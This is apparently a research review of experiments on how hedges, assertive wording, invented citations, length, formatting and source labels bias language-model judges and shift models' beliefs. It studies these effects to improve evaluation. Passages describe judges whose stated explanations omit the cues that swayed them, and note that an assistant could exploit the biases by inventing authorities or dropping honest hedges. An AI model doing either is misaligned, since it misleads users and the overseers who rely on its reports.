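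Not all of EMBER's results fit this contrast. Hedging a right answer lowered the performance of Llama-3-70B by 16.5 points in comparisons and 3.0 in single judgments, but it lowered that of GPT-4o by 5.0 points in comparisons and 19.0 in single judgments. The two parts of EMBER use different questions, and only the single judgments come with a reference, so comparing the parts does not isolate the effect of the form of judgment. Still, GPT-4o's figures show that wording can affect a judge even when it judges answers one at a time.

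### Judges without a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer can check the candidate against it and ignore the tone. When a judge has to predict the outcome of advice, such as whether a wall will dry, it has no reference answer because the outcome has not happened yet. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

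Among experiments in which models scored answers one at a time without a reference answer, a study of job interviews found the largest penalty for hedging. For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote confident and hedged versions of the same answers to 100 interview questions. Seven language models scored each version on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model favored the confident answers. The models then decided whether to advance each candidate based on the candidate's ten scores. Candidates who hedged were more likely to be rejected or to advance only with reservations.

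A hiring decision is partly a forecast of how someone will do in a job, so this study is closer to outcome prediction than EMBER is. But the models did not have to predict what would happen if the company hired the candidate. Interviewers also care how people communicate, so a lower score for an answer full of "sort of" and "it seems like" is easier to justify in an interview than in a quiz. That reason would not justify predicting a worse outcome for hedged advice about paint.

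Newer judges do well when the question has a settled answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired an assertive wrong answer with a hedged right one on 500 questions about common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0 percent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent. The researchers did not report results for the same pairs in neutral wording, so the remaining errors may be unrelated to the confident wording. Strong models may also have learned these answers in training, which would give them something like a reference answer.

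Judges do not seem to have become less sensitive to presentation in general. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias on judges that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. These figures average many kinds of cue, so they cannot show whether hedges in particular matter less than in 2024.

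The judge's instructions also affect how much confident wording changes its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports tests that made one of two candidates more assertive. The probability of the verdict moved by at most 2 percentage points under the most resistant prompt, 4 to 11 points under an ordinary prompt, and 8 to 14 points under the most susceptible one. A single figure for the effect of confidence on language-model judges would therefore mean little without the prompt that produced it.

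### Human raters

Lee and colleagues also had nine people each mark 100 of the quiz answers. Three saw the neutral versions, three the strengthened ones and three the hedged ones, and their accuracy was 87.3, 87.3 and 87.0 percent respectively. The groups were small, but an effect as large as GPT-4o's would probably have been visible. The researchers concluded that language-model judges penalize hedges in a way that people do not.

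*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had reached a less favorable conclusion about people. The researchers told five language models to write either cautiously or with authority, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the texts, and then checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
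|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which contained the most. A separate group rated overall quality, and their ratings rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). The figures in the last column are rough because the researchers themselves checked only 300 texts across five kinds of instruction.

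The most important difference between the studies is probably that EMBER's annotators had the correct answer on the screen and only needed to see whether the candidate matched it. Hosking's crowdworkers received a fixed payment per pair of texts and had to look facts up in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Checking took effort, and an authoritative tone gave them a reason to skip it. Similarly, Sah and colleagues' participants paid for feedback less often after hearing from a confident adviser.

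EMBER added a phrase to an existing answer, while Hosking and colleagues had models write new texts, so the content changed along with the tone. Cautious texts were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When the question was how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious answer included a disclaimer that it knew little about the drink and instructions for making ordinary gin. Its assertive answer gave a sloe gin recipe. Someone following the two answers would end up with different drinks, so a judge should predict different outcomes. The change in content makes the quality ratings unreliable as a measure of the effect of tone, but the comparison between crowdworkers and researchers is still valid because both groups marked the same kinds of text.

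People without a reference answer may therefore be as easy to sway as the models. EMBER's human result is a poor guide to how people would rate advice, because they would have no reference answer to check it against.

### What to expect from forecasts

A judge that predicts outcomes is in the same position as Hosking's crowdworkers and Kharchenko's interviewers, so wording could well influence it more than it influenced GPT-4o-mini in Datta and Baitalik's test. GPT-4o-mini almost always rejected assertive wrong answers, but this depended on its ability to tell which answer was wrong. A judge choosing between sealing paint and a search for a leaking gutter has much less basis for resisting a confident tone if the prompt doesn't reveal where the water comes from.

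A forecast is also more sensitive than a yes-or-no verdict. If an answer is hedged, a judge's confidence in it might fall from 95 percent to 70, and the judge would still say yes. Datta and Baitalik's final results are compatible with a shift of that size, which would matter a great deal in a predicted probability, but their design could not detect one.

EMBER's ordering suggests that most of the effect would come from a penalty on hedges, with little or no bonus for added confidence. Testing this requires a neutral version of the advice as well as the assertive and hedged ones. Without the neutral version, a researcher cannot tell whether "Sealing paint will fix this" raised the forecast or "I think" lowered it. A penalty on hedges would reward an assistant for leaving out honest doubts, even if it never learned to overstate its confidence.

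Part of a judge's penalty for hedging could be justified. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of how language models express uncertainty, 64.0 percent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2 percent of answers without a hedge. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so the absence of a hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Judges in EMBER have a reference answer and don't need this evidence, so EMBER can count every point lost on a right answer as an error. A study of forecasts cannot do this, because its judges have no reference answer. The researchers also added the hedges in EMBER themselves, so those hedges carried no information about whether an answer was right.

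Asking a judge which version would leave the user better off would be a poor way to measure the effect on forecasts, because the result could be 1,276 to 0 even if the two forecasts differed by only one percentage point. The quiz also doesn't test whether people follow the advice, because an answer is right or wrong whether or not anyone acts on it.

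## Experiments on citations, length, fluency and formatting

An assistant can change how the damp-wall advice comes across without adding or removing hedges. It can name a standards board, use three paragraphs where one would do, fix its grammar, or set out the two coats of paint as a numbered list. Researchers have tested all of these changes on language-model judges, usually by asking a judge which of two answers is better. The judges graded the answers but did not predict what would happen to anyone who followed them.

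The first tests came soon after developers began using language models as judges. Zheng and colleagues padded answers with repetition, and Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared clumsy but correct answers with fluent ones full of errors. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen, Chen and colleagues compared people with models as judges. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?*, they found a weakness for appeals to authority and another for attractive formatting, which they called "beauty bias". Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, then covered twelve kinds of bias in one automated test.

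### Counting changed verdicts

Ye and colleagues had a judge compare two answers, used a language model to alter one of them, and had the judge compare the pair again. Their robustness rate is the percentage of verdicts that stay the same. Because verdicts can vary between runs, they also repeated comparisons with nothing changed, and the consistency rate is the percentage of verdicts that stay the same in those repeats. The table subtracts both rates from 100 to show how many verdicts in 100 changed.

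| Judge | Same pair again | Invented reference added | Same pair again | One answer lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.4 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 21.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4 | 11.6 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 9.6 | 22.1 | 0.6 | 11.6 |

Adding an invented reference changed about a third of ChatGPT's verdicts, far more than changed when the same comparisons were repeated without it. GPT-4 Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts when the reference was added, but it also changed 14% on repetition alone, so the reference accounted for only one percentage point.

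The table cannot show whether references matter more than length, because the researchers tested them on different material. They added references to 150 pairs from collections of human preferences, where the two answers are often close in quality. They lengthened answers in 500 pairs on mathematics and science, where one answer is more clearly better. Ye and colleagues suggest that a cue has more effect when the answers are close. The robustness rate also doesn't distinguish the direction of a change, so some of the changed verdicts may have gone against the altered answer. Some judges were biased against very long answers.

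### Named authorities and references

A researcher can add authority with a label outside the answer or with a reference inside it. A label gives tighter control because the answer's wording stays the same. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) took 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and accompanied each answer with a sentence stating a source. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when it was attributed to "a human expert in the field" and the second to an unknown source, and 44 percent of the time when the labels were swapped.

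Calling the author a human instead of an expert reduced this shift from 18 points to 7. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the dates were reversed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58 and 42 percent.

These shifts may be reasonable, because experts do tend to explain their own field better than outsiders do, and an explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. The labels were false, but the judge could not have detected that. This defense is weaker for fiction, since a story's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Yet when the researchers used pairs of short stories, swapping the labels "human" and "language model" moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22.

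Invented references in answers mislead recent judges. Yin and colleagues had a language model add fictitious studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to wrong answers about common misconceptions, while the right answers stayed plain. They also tested judges on mathematics problems in which the wrong answer had elaborate formatting, and on another set designed to expose a preference for longer answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the right answer.

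| Judge | Invented references | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 97.6 | 94.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 91.2 | 76.4 |

The researchers again had no version of the pairs without the cues, but lack of knowledge probably does not explain much of Gemma's result. On the same collection of questions, Gemma chose the right answer 92.8 percent of the time when the wrong one was only assertive, so the references and jargon seem to have lowered its accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

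Part of this effect comes from content, because a reference usually adds a claim. A recommendation from a real board would be evidence about the paint. A judge with search access can check whether the National Damp Standards Board exists. Without search, a judge should rely on how often assistants' references are real and support the claims they are cited for.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with a real reference, an invented one or none. The models responded to the claims instead of grading answers, and a separate model marked their responses as right or wrong. Adding an invented reference to a true claim raised every model's error rate, by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and up to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real references also raised it for six of the seven. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increase was 16 points with real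 references and 20 with invented ones. The journal's standing made no consistent difference.

If the models had treated references as evidence, a real source for a true claim should have helped, and a leading journal should have counted for more than an obscure one. But the real references were often irrelevant. About half of the references came from a different field than the claim, and for general knowledge the researchers used details from papers in law, science and medicine. There is some reason to be suspicious of a claim about geography that cites a medical journal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how models treat a source that supports the claim.

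On false claims, invented references made Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini less likely to err, apparently because the models became more sceptical, but made the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini more likely to err. Citing an invented damp board could therefore lower one judge's forecast for the wall and raise another's.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the numbered list in each of 23 answers without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. The judges then chose between the padded and original answers. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. All three judges, including the two that usually preferred the padding, correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

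Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 also ranked correct answers of about 50 words below answers of about 100 words that contained several small factual errors. This result is harder to interpret because the instructions told judges to consider the level of detail, and an answer half as long usually has less detail.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two kinds of answer pairs to separate padding from useful detail. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded a short answer without adding facts, raising the average length from 64 words to 178. An unbiased judge should call these a tie. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40 percent of its length, so the longer version was more complete.

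Soumik's bias score is the proportion of verdicts favoring the answer with the cue minus the proportion favoring the one without it. It runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. If a judge picks the longer answer in 35 of 50 pairs and the shorter one in 15, its score is +0.40. The table also includes formatting scores, from pairs that present the same content as formatted text and as plain prose.

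| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |

Llama and the two Gemini models favored longer answers even when the extra length added nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o showed no clear preference. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. The control was also imperfect, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the answer meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the pairs by their actual length.

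All five judges almost always recognized the complete answer, as a forecaster of outcomes should. Explaining how to check the gutter makes advice about a damp wall longer, but it also gives the user a better chance of a dry wall, so it should raise the forecast. Describing the paint three times should not change the forecast. Lowering the forecast for every long answer would correct for this kind of repetition, but it would also make the forecast too low for answers that are longer because they include useful steps.

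Of the three newer judges that Yin and colleagues tested, only Gemma 4 had a serious problem with length, choosing the wrong answer in almost a quarter of the pairs. The other two did so in 5 or 6 percent. Because length hardly affects some judges, developers have to test their own judge before correcting for it.

### Fluent prose

Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to write several kinds of answer to 40 general questions. Some were correct and well written. For others, GPT-4 kept the facts right but imitated either an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes or an intermediate learner who makes grammatical ones. Another group was well written but contained factual errors. The researchers checked the answers by hand and corrected those that did not fit the instructions.

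Two models, crowdworkers, and 20 people with postgraduate degrees from English-speaking countries then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. All players start with the same rating and gain points by winning. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 percent, with a tie counting as half a win. The ratings below are for answers of about 100 words.

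| Answer | Crowdworkers | Expert annotators | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well written | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Well written, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Well written, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

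GPT-4 rated fluent answers with major errors 90 Elo points above correct answers with bad grammar, which gives the fluent answers an expected score of about 63 percent in a direct comparison. Claude-1 made the same mistake, though its ratings were less extreme. Expert annotators rated the correct answers 216 points higher, for an expected score of about 78 percent. Crowdworkers barely distinguished between the two.

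Some of the major errors were obvious. One fluent answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and at least five hours of Netflix. The judges' prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail as criteria, but not the quality of the English. Judges asked to predict how stressed the person would be in a month might have given more weight to the coffee advice, but the experiment did not include a question like that.

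GPT-4 wrote a new answer for each condition instead of adding mistakes to a fixed text, so the content varied along with the grammar. Bad grammar can also change what a user does. "Put paint two coat after dry" could mean two coats once the wall is dry, or a second coat once the first is dry. A judge would be right to predict more failures from it. If the meaning is clear, grammar should affect the prediction only as evidence of what the adviser knows about damp, and it is probably weak evidence.

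The two models date from 2023, so their verdicts are a poor guide to how much grammar matters to current judges. The problem may also come up less often now, since assistants rarely make grammatical mistakes. It would still affect a judge that compares an assistant's advice with advice from people, such as forum replies.

### Lists and other markup

Soumik measured the formatting scores in the earlier table using pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, so a habit of picking the first answer could not produce the scores. They ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama scored slightly higher on length (+0.44) than on formatting (+0.40), contrary to Soumik's conclusion that formatting affected every judge more than length did.

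The preference for formatting depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted answer in all 20 comparisons on mathematics. On creative writing, Claude favoured neither style, Gemini slightly favoured formatting, and GPT-4o clearly favoured plain prose, at −0.45. Some of this variation looks sensible, because headings and numbered steps can make a calculation easier to follow but add little to a story.

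Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs to see whether readers share the preference. They chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time and agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs. Four of the five models chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time. Two people, one of them the researcher, are far too few to establish what readers in general like, but the comparison suggests that the models were much more consistent than people about a choice that hardly matters.

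Such consistency need not mean a strong preference, as with GPT-4o-mini's 1,276 wins for assertive wording. Yin and colleagues' results on mathematics suggest the preference is weak. Their judges compared wrong answers that had equations and step headings with right answers in plain text, and still chose the right one in 91 to 98 percent of pairs. These judges were newer than Soumik's, so the comparison is rough, but formatting seems to affect the choice between answers of equal quality and seldom to make judges choose a wrong answer over a right one.

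Formatting influenced judges most when the answers were equal in quality, as two versions of the same paint advice are. If a judge forecasts the outcome of each version separately, its forecasts might still be almost identical.

A list can also help the person following the advice. Someone halfway through the job can find the drying time more quickly in a numbered step than in a paragraph, and may make fewer mistakes, so a small difference between the forecasts would be reasonable. If the prompt specifies that the user brushed on both coats correctly and left them to dry for the right time, that advantage disappears and the two forecasts should match.

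### Whether judges mention the cues they use

In *The Silent Judge*, the labels for authorship and date shifted the verdicts of both judges, but none of their explanations mentioned a label. The explanations instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, so a developer reading them would not have detected the labels' influence.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges again rarely or never mentioned the labels. Swapping the dates on pairs of stories moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and none of the explanations mentioned a date.

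On factual questions, two open models' explanations mentioned the dates more often, in 46 percent of cases for Gemma 3 27B and 57 percent for Qwen3-235B. Many explanations still omitted them, although the dates moved the models' choices by 37 and 32 points. Explanations were unreliable in the other direction too, because they sometimes cited labels that had little effect. Qwen3's explanations referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46 percent of cases, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

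Both studies asked for the choice first and a brief reason after it, which may have led judges to leave secondary influences out of their explanations, since the verdict was already fixed and there was little room to mention them. Explanations may also be more open about references inside an answer than about labels outside it. In case studies by Ye and colleagues, the judges' explanations gave citations as a reason for favoring an answer, even though the citations were fake. A judge can present a citation as a merit of the answer, which is harder to do with a sentence about who wrote it.

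*Faithful or Fabricated?* examined how padding and assertive wording affect the explanations that judges give for their verdicts. Five small open models compared summaries with equivalent content after the researchers had padded one or made it more assertive. Under an ordinary prompt, padding raised the probability of a verdict for the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30 to 55 percent of the explanations echoed the cue, for example by describing the padding as useful detail. With assertive wording, 48 to 67 percent of the explanations echoed the cue. A judge might, for example, describe a confident tone as precision.

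Misleading labels affected the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. In those cases, about 43 percent of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned toward the label, compared with 10 percent or less for three of the other models. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic measure of similarity, with no check by human readers and no margins of error. They suggest that an explanation can hide a cue's influence. A judge swayed by padding or tone can write about detail or precision instead, giving the reader no reason to suspect the cue.

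Asking a judge to check for authority bias only partly helps. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 look for bias in judging prompts, both identified the appeal to authority in 84 percent of cases. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review its own verdicts for the same bias. In the errors it failed to correct, its review typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labeled the verdict unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

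A forecast for the damp wall could likewise come with a sensible paragraph about moisture and sealing paint, whether or not the invented standards board had raised the probability. To find out whether it had, a researcher has to remove the mention of the board from the advice and ask for the forecast again.

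## Experiments on how wording moves a model's beliefs and probabilities

Advice usually comes with claims about the user's situation. Suppose the assistant recommends sealing paint for the damp wall and adds that the leak behind the patch has stopped. A judge that predicts the outcome has to decide how far to believe this claim, because the forecast depends on it:

P(dry) = P(leak has stopped) × P(dry if it has stopped) + P(leak continues) × P(dry if it continues)

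Suppose a painted wall has a 70 percent chance of drying if a leak has stopped and a 20 percent chance if it continues. A judge that puts the chance that the leak has stopped at 40 percent forecasts a 40 percent chance of drying (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40). If the words "the leak has definitely stopped" raise that belief to 90 percent, the forecast rises to 65 percent, a gain of 5 points for every 10 points of belief.

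Several research groups have measured how wording changes what a model believes, which is only one step of a forecast. Most of their experiments don't involve advice, and none examines what happens to a person who follows advice.

### False statements in nineteen forms

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) built EoBench, a benchmark of 65,778 false statements. They took 3,462 facts, such as the capital of France, replaced each right answer with a wrong one, and wrote each falsehood in 19 forms that differ in grammar, certainty, tone and the source they give.

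The researchers ran 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size). After each statement, they asked whether London is the capital of France and, separately, whether Paris is. They counted a model as following the false statement only if it answered yes about London and no about Paris. For each model, they used only facts it got right without the statement, and they excluded two models that got too few right. For the other 16, they calculated how often the model followed the statement and ranked the forms by that rate.

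| Form | Example | Compared with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed tone | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | More persuasive |
| Imperative | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | More persuasive |
| Formal tone | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | More persuasive |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | More persuasive |
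| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Less persuasive |
| Belief report | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Less persuasive |

Suppositions and emotional appeals were also more persuasive, while questions and counterfactuals were less persuasive. Statements with "definitely" were in neither group. This matches EMBER, where hedges lowered judges' ratings but confident phrases did not raise them.

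Some of the persuasive forms may not have changed any beliefs. A model that answers yes after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be answering within the supposition, and "Remember that" is also an instruction the model may only be following. The results for weak certainty and for authority are easier to interpret, and both are relevant to the damp-wall advice.

The statistical test compares rankings, so it shows which forms persuade more but not by how much. The clearest figure in the paper's text is for Qwen3-8B, whose instruction-tuned version sided with the false statements 18.1 percent more than the untuned version. Most instruction-tuned models, however, followed the statements no more often than their untuned versions.

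Larger Llama and Gemma models also followed false statements less than smaller ones, and the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma accepted nearly all of them. But in several model families, the differences between groups of forms grew with size. A large model may therefore believe fewer false claims overall but depend more on how they are worded.

### Learned facts and hearsay

EoBench records only whether a model accepts a statement. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much a new sentence changes the probability a model gives a statement, which is closer to what happens in a forecast. Each item has a short scene, a statement about the scene, and a new sentence that should make the statement more or less likely. The model estimates the statement's probability twice, in separate conversations, once without the new sentence and once with it. The prompt introduces the same sentence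 either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that".

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and a particular way of running it. With "learned", the average movement in the expected direction was between 16.1 and 28.9 percentage points. With "someone said", the average movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 configurations. The table shows some of the newer models and both exceptions.

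| Model | Movement with "learned" (points) | Reduction with "someone said" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 |

A smaller movement for hearsay is reasonable, because an unnamed person may be wrong. The word "learned" also implies that the sentence is true, so the two introductions differ in evidence as well as style. If anonymous remarks were true four times in five and carried no information otherwise, a fact that moves the probability by 25 points when certain should move it by 20 as hearsay. The reduction in GPT-6.1 Sol is close to this. But nobody knows the right figure for these items. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the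 probability, and Jhang does not say how large each update should be.

In all seven configurations for which Jhang compared the rates, the probability moved in the wrong direction more often with hearsay. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened with 12.5 percent of the sentences instead of 7.9 percent. A simple discount for hearsay cannot fully explain this, because it would shrink movements without reversing them. In one item about two college football players, the new sentence claimed that all the players were ten years old. With "learned", Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability for the statement from 80 percent to 0. With "someone said", it raised the probability to 100 percent. Jhang suggests that models may have picked up the conversational habit of saying "someone said" about claims the speaker does not quite believe.

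Some models also discounted hearsay more when it counted against a statement than when it supported it. With supporting sentences, GPT-6.1 Sol moved up 25.9 points for "learned" and 23.3 for "someone said". With opposing sentences, it moved down 24.7 and 16.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar difference. If the same happened in the damp wall example, a neighbor's remark that the gutter still leaks would be discounted more than a remark that someone has fixed it, and the forecast would be too optimistic. Jhang noticed the pattern afterwards and did not test it separately, and the small model OLMo-2 showed the reverse.

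Detecting such effects in forecasts will take many items, because models' answers vary even when the wording doesn't. When Jhang asked the same question twice, GPT-6.1 Sol's two probabilities differed by 2.3 points on average and Qwen3-8B's by 9.6, which is more than the entire effect of hearsay on Qwen3-8B. Extreme answers can also hide an effect. About a quarter of GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities were at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent, so they had little room to become more extreme.

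### Named experts and other sources

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared stronger sources than "someone". They added a sentence to yes-or-no questions saying, for example, that nine domain experts had all answered no. In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. The group's answer was right half the time in every version. The table shows how often the four models tested gave the group's answer when it was wrong.

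| Questions | Accuracy with no group | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 88–90% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 89–96% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 62–87% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

An answer attributed to friends had about the same influence as one attributed to language models. The large difference came from attributing the same answer to "experts".

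For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. On reading questions, nine wrong experts shifted the log odds toward their answer by 7.97 on average, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 2,900. The factor was about 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends. Bayes' rule would justify a factor of 2,900 for nine independent experts who are each right about 71 percent of the time. The experts in the experiment were no more accurate than a coin flip, but the model could not detect this, just as the judges in *The Silent Judge* could not detect that their labels were false.

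Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, show that a source can influence a model even if it doesn't exist, so an assistant can exploit the same response by inventing an expert. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each came from a different made-up source. The models could not know the right answer, so any consistent preference had to come from the source.

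Most models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without, and sources with more readers or followers to those with fewer. The researchers had invented every agency and newspaper, so a judge may well give some credit to a source with a name like the National Damp Standards Board because of the name alone.

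Repetition could reverse these preferences, with models often choosing a less credible source's information over a more credible source's when the former appeared more than once. Padding might therefore raise a forecast as well as a grade, if repeating three times that the leak has stopped makes the claim more believable. Schuster and colleagues also asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' answer was the opposite of the preference shown by their choices, so asking a judge which sources it trusts is unreliable.

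A preference for official sources can do harm when models can't tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could do so, in nearly 670,000 trials. The models were close to chance at updating more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Popularity influenced them about twice as much as reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

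The stated source of an answer does not always affect whether a model adopts it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave two models wrong draft answers to questions they could answer correctly by themselves. GPT-4o-mini switched to the wrong answer in 27 percent of cases when the prompt credited the draft to a teammate, 25 percent when it credited an unverified tool, and 28 percent when it named no source. Without the draft, the figure was 2 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 was less easily misled, but its results showed no significant difference between labels either.

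These results are compatible with Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, in which friends and language models also had about the same influence. None of the labels mentioned an expert. The drafts also contained a message that the models could read, whereas the nine experts supplied only a yes or a no. A label probably matters more when the model has little other information.

The medical evidence is closer to real advice. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health information. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted into each, social media discussions, and 300 invented cases that physicians had checked. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears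 legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in the discharge notes more often than errors in social media. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default.

That conclusion goes a little further than the comparison allows, because the notes and the social media discussions differed in their false claims as well as their style, and a doctor's note is generally a better source than a stranger's post. The researchers also tested only whether models caught the false advice, not what they predicted for a patient who followed it. Still, a model that misses a harmful recommendation in a discharge note is unlikely to predict the harm.

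If a judge must also predict whether users will follow the advice, it has to predict what will persuade them, and they may respond to different cues than it does. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments about persuasive arguments with records of which arguments had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. Models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to overlap in topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A judge could therefore overestimate how many users will follow advice to paint a wall if the advice cites a standards board.

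### When the model already has an opinion

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, provide the main evidence against a large role for wording. They asked models to rate the persuasiveness of 27,756 arguments on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation. A bare assertion that matched the beliefs a model had acquired in training scored higher than a well-made argument for the other side, even when the prompt told the model to judge the rhetoric alone. In 88 percent of the failures, the model had inflated a rating because the position matched its beliefs. The researchers found the same problem when models graded essays and debates.

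A forecaster is often right to rely on prior beliefs. Paint cannot stop a leaking gutter, so a judge should predict a wet wall however well the assistant words its advice to paint. But Zahraei and colleagues chose topics on which developers train models to hold firm positions. A model has no such position on the cause of damp in a particular bedroom, so their result is weak evidence of how far wording would move its beliefs about that cause.

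The two sets of findings are consistent if wording matters most when the model is least certain. This would happen if a confident phrase always multiplied the odds of a claim by the same factor, such as 1.5. A model that gave the claim a 50 percent chance would then move to 60 percent, while one that started at 5 percent would move only to about 7, and one that started at 95 percent only to about 97.

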